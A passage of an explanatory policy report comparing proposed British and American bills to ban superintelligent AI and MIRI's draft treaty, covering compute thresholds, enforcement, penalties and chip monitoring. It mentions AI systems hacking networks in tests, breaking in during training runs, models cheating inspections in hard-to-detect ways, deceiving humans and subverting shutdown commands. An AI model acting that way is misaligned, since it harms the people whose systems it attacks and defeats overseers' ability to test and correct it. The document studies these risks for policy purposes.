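- manipulating people into doing serious harm to themselves or others, or into acting against public safety or national security;
- obtaining enough money to acquire staff, infrastructure or other resources;
- designing, making or procuring dangerous technologies, such as biological weapons or armed drones.

A system has one of these skills only if it can exercise the skill "independently". Section 5 therefore covers a model that chooses a target and breaks in by itself, but not one that helps a human hacker write part of a program. A system still counts as acting independently if human involvement is "nominal or perfunctory", or if the person is merely carrying out the system's instructions. The manipulation clause exempts opinions and other conduct that the European Convention on Human Rights protects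 as free expression.

The bill forbids work designed to produce a "material improvement" in one of these skills, but it does not forbid owning a system that has them. An improvement is material if someone with relevant expertise would see "a meaningful increase" in what the system can do. The minister would also have to prescribe precautions against such improvements, including filtering hazardous content out of training data.

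Section 6 names one accelerant, automated AI research and development, and the bill forbids it outright. The ban applies when AI does a substantial part of the research with "material autonomy", meaning that it influences the aims, designs or methods and no human has approved these before each important stage. Larkspur could let its chatbot write the code for an experiment that an employee had designed, but could not let it choose the experiment and run it without approval.

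Section 5 disregards human involvement that is only nominal, but section 6 has no equivalent rule. A company could therefore employ someone to approve every stage of an automated research programme without reading the proposals, and argue that the AI never had material autonomy. The definition of material autonomy also refers to its own subsection, when it should presumably refer to the previous one. Both faults would be easy to fix.

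### Precursors in the American bill

Del Schlangen reports in the libertarian magazine Reason (November 2026) that the American bill defines a precursor characteristic as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. They include hacking and the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists an AI's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

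The American list is harsher than the British one because it applies to the system itself. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays any of the six listed capabilities, and deployment includes a company's internal use. A university that downloaded a model capable of hacking would possess a forbidden system, even if it never tried to improve the model.

Some of the American traits also lack the limits in the British bill. The deception trait, as Roll Call describes it, could apply to a program that bluffs at poker. The British bill counts manipulation only when a reasonable person would foresee serious harm or a threat to public safety, public health or national security.

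Even a detailed list can miss things it should cover. The American assault weapons ban of 1994 identified rifles by model and by features, and left many equally powerful hunting rifles legal because they lacked those features. A list of AI skills could fail in the same way if superintelligence came by a route nobody had listed. The British bill lets the minister add skills and accelerants by regulation, with Parliament's approval, which deals with this risk better than a fixed list would.

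### Training compute

The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that the pause in the American bill would cover any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, and that the head of the new department would adjust this threshold every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of examples), and companies could not deploy systems they had not yet released. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing requirement starts above 10^26 operations.

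A simple rule gives the approximate training compute of most language models:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text a model learns from, on average a little shorter than a word. The factor of 6 comes from using each parameter in about two operations when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure calculates how to correct the model.

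Suppose Larkspur plans to train a successor with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 operations, or 9 × 10^24, which is 10 percent under the American threshold, so Larkspur may go ahead.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | At least 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 15 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 100 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
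| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

Many recent models use only some of their parameters on each token. Only those parameters count when calculating training compute, so a very large model can need less compute than a smaller one.

This definition gives developers clearer notice of what is forbidden than any other. The first two rows show its drawback, because two trillion extra tokens would not turn a harmless model into a dangerous one. Hernández predicts that policymakers will choose compute limits because they are easy to measure, and that companies will then design around them. Larkspur could avoid the limit by stopping training at 15 trillion tokens.

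Hernández would prefer thresholds like those in nuclear agreements, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Compute can be measured, like plutonium, but the amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends largely on physics, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI keeps falling as methods improve. The fall in the cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date. The yearly adjustment in the American bill is a sensible response. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, changing the definition would require a joint resolution of Congress, which would probably be too slow.

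A training threshold does not count compute used after training, whatever number it is set at. A model that writes out thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers can often solve problems it would get wrong if it answered immediately. Developers can also run many copies together, as OpenAI did in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

Running a model takes little computation by comparison, about two operations per parameter for each token. If Larkspur ran a thousand copies of its 100-billion-parameter model and each wrote 10 million tokens, they would use about 2 × 10^21 operations, a five-thousandth of the American threshold. Yet a thousand copies working on one problem for that long might be able to do things that a single short conversation with the model would never reveal.

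Legislators could also count the compute used to run a model, but this would catch the wrong companies. If Larkspur's customers together generated a trillion tokens a day, mostly recipes and emails, the chatbot would pass 10^25 operations in 50 days. A compute threshold works better for choosing which models to inspect, which is roughly how Hawley and Blumenthal use it, than for defining dangerous AI.

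### Would today's models be illegal?

Outside estimates put the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. The leading models of late 2026 are almost certainly above the American threshold, so the pause would stop their developers from training them further, as the sponsors intend. It is harder to tell whether the permanent prohibitions would also apply to these models.

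The most relevant evidence on hacking comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's most difficult simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, so both models had to do original security research to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

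The institute ran the tests without active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. Defeating an undefended company network takes far less capability than defeating the British armed forces, so the result does not make GPT-6.2 Astra a superintelligence under section 3. A determined prosecutor might still argue that it is one, because "circumvent" can be read broadly. A model that could attack power stations without the police being able to trace it would arguably circumvent the police.

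The American bill's precursor rules, however, would appear to forbid GPT-6.2 Astra, because on any reasonable reading the model has the capacity to hack. The institute turned OpenAI's safeguards off for the test, but that is a weak defense for OpenAI, because safeguards make a model refuse to hack without removing its capacity to do so.

On automated research, Schlangen cites a November 2026 estimate from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. Most of a doubling would mean that AI alone raised the rate of progress by over 50 percent. The estimate doesn't cover messier work, where progress may have been slower.

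Schlangen accepts that people could argue about whether this means AI can "greatly accelerate" research, but points out that the bill also forbids the capacity to "automate" it, without a qualifier like "greatly". The sponsors say in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". Schlangen concludes that, by their account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have already built.

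Schlangen is right about the likely effect of the text, although the clause can be read more narrowly. "The process" of AI research might mean the whole process, from choosing a question to releasing a model, and people still direct much of that at Anthropic even though Claude writes most of the code. Casar gives this reading some support in the press release, where he describes the target as the capacity "for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". But the narrow reading doesn't fit well with "greatly accelerate", which plainly covers AI that helps human researchers, and it doesn't affect the hacking trait.

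Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, told Roll Call that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. This is true of the pause, which has a compute threshold, but it does not answer the complaint about precursors, because a small model that could hack would also be illegal. A better defence is that the sponsors want the bill to reach existing models. Casar promises in the press release that it would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, and the new department would supervise their removal, so a company could keep its chatbot if it took the hacking ability out.

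Banning a dangerous capability without damaging a useful one may be very hard. A model that can find a flaw to repair it can usually find the same flaw to exploit it, and removing the second ability would damage the first. Section 13 of the British bill reflects this difficulty by requiring the minister's precautions to cover capabilities that are harmless in themselves but bring "transferable gains" in a forbidden skill.

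According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar considers it critical that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. Schlangen notes that the bill uses the term only once and doesn't define it. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" on self-improvement alone, which would avoid the trouble with hacking and deception. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed back to the September bill. The British section 6 would be a better model, once its gap was closed, because it depends on whether people or machines direct the research. Inspectors could check that against a company's records more easily than decide what "greatly" means.

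### What the British bill would mean for the next model

The British bill would create fewer problems for existing models, because it restricts improvement and automated research but does not make it a crime to own a system that can hack. Developing their successors could still be illegal. Any expert would call the step from GPT-5.6 Sol, which never broke into the institute's network, to GPT-6.2 Astra a material improvement in a forbidden skill. Had OpenAI done that work in Britain under the bill, it could have faced prosecution even if it had only wanted to make the model better at programming.

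A prosecution would rest on recklessness. If someone's work materially improves a precursor skill, section 8 presumes that the work carried a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer ignored the risk, or went ahead where a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. A cautious company would probably avoid releasing any model that was much better at programming. So although the bill is aimed at superintelligence, it could nearly stop the development of more capable general-purpose models in Britain.

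Several provisions in ControlAI's draft address the charge of vagueness. The minister may set tests and thresholds that count as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of a material improvement. The burden of the precautions must be proportionate to the risk. The minister must explain to Parliament how each precaution works and why together they go no further than necessary, and review that explanation at least every six months. An individual who took part in someone else's offence has a defence if they did not intend to, could not reasonably have known what they were contributing to, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A self-reporting scheme would keep people from hiding accidents for fear of prosecution.

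Hernández wants strict liability, under which a developer who crosses the line is guilty whatever they meant or knew. That would be unfair under the British definitions, because honest experts could disagree about where the line is. Strict liability suits a numerical limit much better. ControlAI requires intention or recklessness for its main offence, which makes the vaguer definitions easier to defend but gives companies more room to contest a charge.

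Most of the answers also depend on regulations that do not exist yet. A capability counts as a precursor skill only once the minister has described it in regulations, and the bill sets no deadline for doing so. The law would come into force three months after Royal Assent, but the minister would have six months to create the self-reporting scheme. For up to three months, a laboratory that discovered an accidental breach could not be sure reporting it was safe. Parliament could prevent this by delaying the offences until the regulations were ready.

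## How would the British and American bills be enforced?

Both bills rely on criminal penalties and on officials with the power to inspect a laboratory and order it to stop. The British bill would give these powers to the Home Secretary, and the American bill to a new cabinet department.

MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reports that ControlAI published the British bill on 7 September, the day before Alex Sobel introduced it. ControlAI had already circulated a draft, which matches accounts of the September bill in outline. However, Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* and Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) both quote the bill's definition of superintelligence with the word "capability", where the draft has "capabilities". The meaning is the same, but the draft was evidently revised,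 so its section numbers and penalties may not exactly match the introduced text.

### Chip suppliers and training precautions

Larkspur, the imaginary chatbot company, would first encounter the British law when it rented chips. Under section 12 of ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary designates suppliers of AI compute, starting with the largest, and publishes a list of them. These suppliers must record how much compute each customer gets. They must also regularly report to the Home Secretary their total capacity and the share going to their biggest customers. A supplier that fails to do this without a reasonable excuse faces a civil penalty.

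Every supplier, designated or not, must tell the Home Secretary if it knows or suspects that someone is using its chips for an offence under the Act. British banks have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering. Suppliers would need the official guidance on what should make them suspicious, because from the outside a training run that produces a hacking model looks much like any other. The scheme is also weaker for a company that uses its own chips, because the company counts as their supplier if it "controls" them and so would be reporting on itself.

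During training, Larkspur would have to take the precautions that the Home Secretary prescribes under section 13. It would have to filter its data and make sure that training does not reward behaviour that builds a forbidden skill. Developers train coding models partly by setting programming tasks, running the model's answers and reinforcing the ones that work. Larkspur would have to leave out tasks that a model can pass by breaking into a machine.

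Ignoring a precaution without a reasonable excuse would be an offence under the British bill, even if the model turned out to be harmless. The Home Secretary would set the size of the fine, but the draft attaches the fine to the wrong subsection, 13(7), which concerns the minister's own duty to review the rules. Read literally, the draft sets no penalty for a company that ignores the rules.

### Intention and recklessness

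Under section 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally doing work designed to develop superintelligence or help develop it. Work designed to improve a precursor skill counts as helping, as does automated AI research. It is no defence that the accused hoped to cure diseases, followed a voluntary safety code, or did the work as a sideline to other research.

People who had no such intention can still be guilty if they were reckless, and section 8 makes recklessness easier to prove. It presumes that a material improvement in a precursor skill carried a substantial risk. It also treats the breach of a section 13 precaution connected with that risk as enough to establish recklessness, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

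The court must consider any extra precautions the company took, but only those meant to prevent superintelligence from being developed. Precautions for managing it afterwards do not count, so Larkspur could not defend itself by showing that its building was very secure.

### Inspections and orders to stop

Inspectors may enter business premises at a reasonable time, copy records, and require the company to let them operate and test its AI systems. They don't need to suspect an offence to inspect a supplier with record-keeping duties. The same is true of a developer with "monitoring obligations" under section 13, but that section mentions only precautions. Unless the regulations create such obligations, an inspector might need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence before visiting Larkspur.

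An inspector can forbid the company to watch or record the tests, or to keep the detailed results, which stops developers from training a model to pass the next inspection. This may not be enough, because the AI Security Institute's research, as Mondaq describes it, suggests that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

The Home Secretary can also issue three kinds of order:

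| Order | Grounds | What it can require | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension notice (section 26) | A reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Stopping an activity, or the use of particular systems, equipment or chips | As long as the notice specifies, with no maximum |
| Preservation notice (section 27) | A reasonable belief that material may be relevant to an investigation or to official duties under the Act | Keeping data, systems and equipment unaltered | As long as the notice specifies, with no maximum |
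| Emergency direction (section 29) | A reasonable belief that a precursor skill is at or near a level that threatens national security, and that the direction is necessary | Stopping or changing an activity, or any other necessary and proportionate step | Up to six months, renewable after a review and a statement to Parliament |

Of these, the emergency direction matters most to a company that has tried to comply, because the Home Secretary can issue one even if nobody has broken the law. Anyone who disobeys an order or obstructs an inspector faces up to two years in prison, a fine, or both.

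The Home Secretary may delegate enforcement to a public authority. The AI Security Institute would be an obvious choice, since it already tests advanced models. The prohibitions also apply to the government, so the Ministry of Defence could not lawfully build a superintelligence.

### Penalties

The maximum sentence for intentionally or recklessly developing superintelligence is life imprisonment. The same maximum applies to intentionally operating a superintelligence or pursuing automated AI research. In sentencing, the court considers how senior the offender was, what they did to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated.

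Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above £180 million. If Larkspur turned over £730 million last year, the maximum would be £73 million. For each day the offence continued, the court could add up to 5 percent of Larkspur's average daily turnover, or £100,000.

After a conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture of anything the offender used or produced in developing superintelligence that is relevant to the offence. This covers the model, its backups, the training data, the research notes and the hardware. The court must then have everything destroyed except what investigators need. The draft does not limit forfeiture to the offender's own property, so a cloud company that rented chips to Larkspur in good faith could apparently lose them. Destroying general-purpose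 chips would also be wasteful, since someone else could use them lawfully.

Section 38 limits all these offences to activity in the United Kingdom, but only a substantial part of the technical, computational, operational or organisational work has to take place there. Larkspur would still be covered if it rented chips in Norway while its engineers ran the project from London. Foreign executives can also be liable if they direct work in Britain, for example by approving its funding or setting its technical objectives. Google executives in California might therefore be liable for a project at Google DeepMind in London. The law would not cover a project carried out wholly in California or Shenzhen, which is why the bill also requires the government to seek an international agreement.

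### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House) would begin with a general pause on advanced AI, lasting until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is operating and has written its rules. Sanders and Casar's summary gives no deadline. The Department of Homeland Security, the newest cabinet department, took over most of its agencies about three months after its founding law passed, but those agencies already existed. The AI department would have to recruit experts and write new rules, which would probably take much longer. A president who disliked the law could not end the pause by leaving the department unstaffed, because that would prolong it.

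After the pause, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a company would need government authorisation to develop or distribute an advanced model, and the model would need approval before deployment. The department could inspect models before release and order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks or subverting shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

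The maximum prison term is 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. *Reason* notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A company could lose its authorisation and forfeit its intellectual property and other assets.

Companies could also face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains this as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. American companies normally get their charters from a state, often Delaware. Reason's account mentions "federally chartered AI companies", so it seems that under the bill the federal government would issue the charters and could later revoke them.

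The British bill carries longer sentences for individuals, while the American bill is harsher on companies. A company could cease to exist under the American bill, whereas under the British one it could pay its fine and carry on with lawful work.

### One accident under both bills

Suppose the British law and its regulations are in force, and Larkspur is training a coding model in Manchester. Halfway through, an engineer named Priya runs a routine test, and the model breaks into eight of ten practice networks without help. A month earlier it managed only one, and nobody at Larkspur intended the improvement.

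Almost any expert would call this a material improvement in a forbidden skill. Larkspur has probably not committed the intentional offence, because it designed the training to improve the model's coding. Whether it was reckless depends on what it did before the test and what it does next:

- If Larkspur took every precaution and stops the training that afternoon, a prosecutor would struggle to show recklessness.
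- If Larkspur skipped the required data filtering, and this contributed to the problem, the breach alone could be enough to convict it.
- If Larkspur's managers read the result and let the training continue, the court must count their failure to act on it. Each further day of an offence is treated as a new offence.

The draft does not require Larkspur to report what Priya found, though the Home Secretary's regulations could. The company that rents chips to Larkspur must report any offence it knows of or suspects, but it probably does not know about the test. Larkspur would still be wise to report the accident, because section 23 provides for a scheme to protect people who report accidental results and can show that they took the prescribed measures.

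Larkspur should also switch the model off without deleting it, because section 19 makes it a crime to destroy records required by section 12 or 13 if the purpose is to conceal them. The Home Secretary could meanwhile send an inspector and issue a preservation notice, an emergency direction or, if an offence seems likely, a suspension notice.

The company, the managers and Priya could all be liable. Section 22 treats anyone who is partly responsible for another person's offence, or who takes part in the work, as having committed the offence too. For the period before the test, Priya could use the bill's defence for people who contribute to an offence unwittingly. She would lose that defence if she kept working on the model after seeing the result.

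If Larkspur were in Texas under the American bill, the training might already be illegal. During the pause, nobody could train a model at or above the threshold of 10^25 operations, whatever the tests found. If the model is below the threshold, or the pause is over and the department has authorised the project, Larkspur still may not continue developing the model or even possess it, because Priya's test shows that it has one of the forbidden precursor traits.

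Larkspur would have to stop and would presumably need to call in the department to supervise the removal of the model's hacking ability. If the removal ruined the model's coding, Larkspur would lose the product it set out to make. If the removal failed, the department could order the company to disable the model.

According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms apply to "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who act recklessly. A manager who let the training continue could therefore face prison, while Priya, an employee with no say in the decision, might not. The sponsors' summary is broader, applying the penalties to any "persons" who violate the prohibitions. Investors would also need to be careful, because the bill forbids funding a system with a precursor trait.

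### Would people hide accidents?

The British draft gives a careful company good reason to report. If it took the prescribed measures, it can expect protection, but staying silent and carrying on could turn an accident into a serious crime. It also risks someone else reporting first, because section 23 reduces the liability of anyone who gives useful information about another person's offence before coming under investigation. A similar offer helps competition authorities break up cartels, since each member fears that another will confess.

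A careless company cannot count on the protection for self-reporting, which depends on having taken the prescribed measures. If it reported itself, it would be confessing without any promise of leniency, although the court may consider its cooperation at sentencing. Concealment carries at most two years in prison, while reckless development can carry a life sentence, so a manager who already fears the life sentence has little to lose by hiding the evidence. The concealment offence also covers only false information under sections 12 and 13 and records that those sections require, so someone who kept quiet about an unexpected skill might not commit it.

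Companies might also cut back on voluntary testing. The test for recklessness refers to a reasonable person with the same knowledge as the accused, and a company that runs fewer tests knows less. Ignorance would not be a complete defence, since failing to consider a risk properly can itself be reckless, and the Home Secretary must require companies to identify some related capabilities. But Anthropic discovered its three break-ins in 2026 by voluntarily searching its old test runs, and a lawyer might have advised against that search if its results could have led to a prosecution under this bill.

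Whistle-blowers make concealment riskier. Section 24 requires anonymous reporting channels, criminal penalties for retaliation, and immunity for people who report in good faith after taking reasonable steps to prevent a breach. However, the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part" (Part 4), and the main development offences are in Part 2. Priya might therefore report her employer and still risk prosecution for working on the model. The drafters surely did not intend this, and Parliament could correct it by extending the immunity to the whole Act.

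The American bill seems more likely to encourage companies to hide accidents. A company that might be dissolved has a strong reason to hide one, and neither the sponsors' summary nor their press release mentions protection for a company that reports its own accident.

Prosecutors may also hesitate to use a penalty that puts thousands of innocent employees out of work. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron, after staff shredded documents. The firm had already collapsed when the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later.

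Recklessness liability would probably make companies more careful, but it would also give careless ones more reason to hide an accident. Strict liability would be worse, because even careful companies would have a crime to hide. It would be better to reward prompt reporting more generously. American aviation regulators waive penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. The British scheme could reduce the penalty for any laboratory that stopped and reported within days, even if it had missed a precaution, and punish deliberate concealment much more severely.

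### Prospects

Sobel is a Labour MP, but the Labour government does not support the bill. He argued in PoliticsHome that a superintelligence would be "a threat actor in its own right" and dangerous to the country that built it. The government told the 70-odd parliamentarians who backed him that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

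A backbencher's bill without government support has to compete for time on a few Fridays each year. If the debate runs out of time, a single MP can block the bill by objecting. The House of Commons set Friday 13 November for the British bill's second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described the bill as unlikely to progress much further.

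Supporters have a better chance of getting parts of the bill into a government law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers are exploring narrower measures against national security risks. The government would have to change its mind to adopt even the emergency direction, which might seem the easiest part to adopt because it deals with an immediate danger and does not require a ban. Mondaq reports that the government recently rejected a "kill switch" for AI emergencies. Others in Parliament are also pressing for some kind of AI law, including the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has called for a new AI bill.

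In the United States, Sanders and Casar introduced their bill on 23 September with the support of several employees of AI companies. One of them, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games", in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, so the bill has a base in the left wing of the Democratic Party. The bill was still in committee in early November.

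The elections of 3 November 2026 did not remove the bill's main obstacles. All unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs. President Trump, who resists federal oversight of AI, stays in office until January 2029. Congress can override a veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house, which would take many Republican votes.

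Days after the elections, Casar began promoting the "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement. According to Reason, he called it "a really important priority" for the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans. A narrower bill could also omit the new department that makes the September bill harder to pass. It would still have to specify how much of a laboratory's research AI may do before someone commits a crime.

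## How would an international ban be checked and enforced?

British and American laws could not stop a laboratory in another country from building superintelligence, so most supporters of a ban also want a treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted the most detailed one so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which has fifteen articles and a long commentary. They regard its numbers as best guesses and admit that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues have since presented it as one form that the prohibition in FLI's Statement on Superintelligence could take.

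### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Other states could join the coalition, but would get a Council seat only if both founders agreed. A technical body would run the monitoring, and either founder could veto its decisions.

Article I forbids members to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to permit activities that "materially advance" towards it. Members must also help, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop countries outside the coalition from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. To make this enforceable, it presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence.

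The limits are numerical:

| Training compute (operations) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the training in advance, on site |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Above 10^23, for further training of an existing model | Forbidden |

Larkspur could keep selling its chatbot, but the planned successor would need nine times the compute the cap allows. The company could instead train a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens, which takes 9.6 × 10^23 floating-point operations. It would first have to show the technical body all its code and data, and it could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions, even above the cap, for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

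The cap is very low by current standards. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 operations, a hundred times the cap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The cap is also much stricter than ControlAI's own plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would require a licence above 10^25 operations and forbid training only above 10^27, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can predict how much training would produce a dangerous model and they wanted some margin for better methods.

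Article V would require owners to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which Nvidia sells for AI work, into a facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. One H100 in efficient use performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 16 would take about two years to reach the cap of 10^24 operations. Companies would still own their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

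Members would have 120 days to find and register every such group. This deadline looks unrealistic even by the draft's own timetable, under which clusters of 10,000 H100s would be registered on the first day, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 not until the second year.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In the sequence they sketch, the two powers start with a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and similar targets. They then warn each other before large training runs and exchange confidential details of their data centres. The full agreement takes effect only after they have negotiated the limits and tried out inspections on each other. The treaty has no expiry date, but it is closer to a very long pause than to a permanent prohibition, because the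 final stages are for learning to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

### Why chips are the point of control

Chips are much harder to move in secret than a new training method or a finished model, either of which a spy can carry across a border on a memory stick. Very few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need.

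Article VI would use this concentration to track each new chip from the factory to a registered building. Plants that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell chips to non-members. Taiwan's disputed status complicates this, but Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. China's growing domestic chip industry is a bigger problem, because a government can more easily hide a supply chain that is entirely within its own country.

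*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on detecting secret data centres. Anyone cheating on a treaty would have good reason to spread their training over many small sites.

Tracking new chips would not locate those already sold. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, was able to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, according to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. They think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100 chips into China.

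Whether anyone could find a secret data centre depends mainly on its size:

| H100s or equivalent | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 operations | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | A huge site with its own power lines, very hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 1.2 days | Unusually large cooling equipment, visible by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
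| 100 | 0.1 MW | 4 months | Little or nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container |

The 10-megawatt line comes from a single study that used a program to look for data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may well do better, and they can also use informants, sales records and electricity bills. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in that study. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government concealed it.

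That gap is serious because a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about four months, matching the largest training runs known today. The draft's best protection against this is probably whistle-blowers, since even a secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers. Article X offers whistle-blowers and their families asylum, and voids any contract that forbids them to speak.

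### Which checks work today?

Once the chips are in a registered building, inspectors have to find out what they are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) finds that counting the hours the chips run would need little new research. Cameras and permanent inspectors are also familiar tools.

Inspectors could physically prevent some kinds of training by allowing only slow cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips that train a model together have to exchange much more data than chips that only run one. With slow cables, Larkspur could still answer its customers' questions but could not train a successor.

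Methods for checking what chips are used for are less developed. Inspectors could ask Larkspur what its chips had done, repeat a sample of the work and compare the results, but the same job can give slightly different results each time. Inspectors would also need to recognise many kinds of work, not just tell training apart from ordinary use. Developers increasingly train models on text written by other models, so a chip that seems to be serving customers may be producing training material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists classifying this work reliably as an unsolved problem.

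In the long run, mechanisms built into the chips could report or block forbidden work without an on-site inspector. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to resist a capable government would take two to five years to develop, and they know of little progress since then.

Until then, the fallback is to turn the chips off, which Article VII requires whenever the technical body cannot be confident about what the chips are doing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. But a shutdown would also stop the chatbots and other services that the treaty is supposed to preserve, so governments would face great pressure to accept weaker assurance.

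The draft also relies on an outdated assumption. Scher and colleagues wrote that, as of August 2025, running existing models did not obviously help much towards superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that AI does much of the work at companies like Anthropic, inspectors would also have to find out what millions of running copies were working on. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that such monitoring might become impossible if governments waited too long.

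### When training gets cheaper

Even perfect inspections would not keep a fixed cap effective while training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year. If methods improve by a factor *r* each year, then after *t* years:

effective compute allowed = cap × *r*^*t*

With *r* = 3, the effective compute allowed under the cap grows tenfold in about 2.1 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3) and a hundredfold in about 4.2 years. By then, a developer could lawfully train a model equivalent to one that takes 10^26 operations today.

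The figure of three comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023, and researchers disagree about the current rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three to four. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines several studies into a figure of about 2.5, though this mainly measures the compute needed to run models, not to train them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models and finds gains from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about ten, but describes the method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

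The highest estimate comes from MIRI itself. A month after the draft appeared, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) put the yearly gain for models from 2023 to 2025 at 16× to 60×. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that this was too high.

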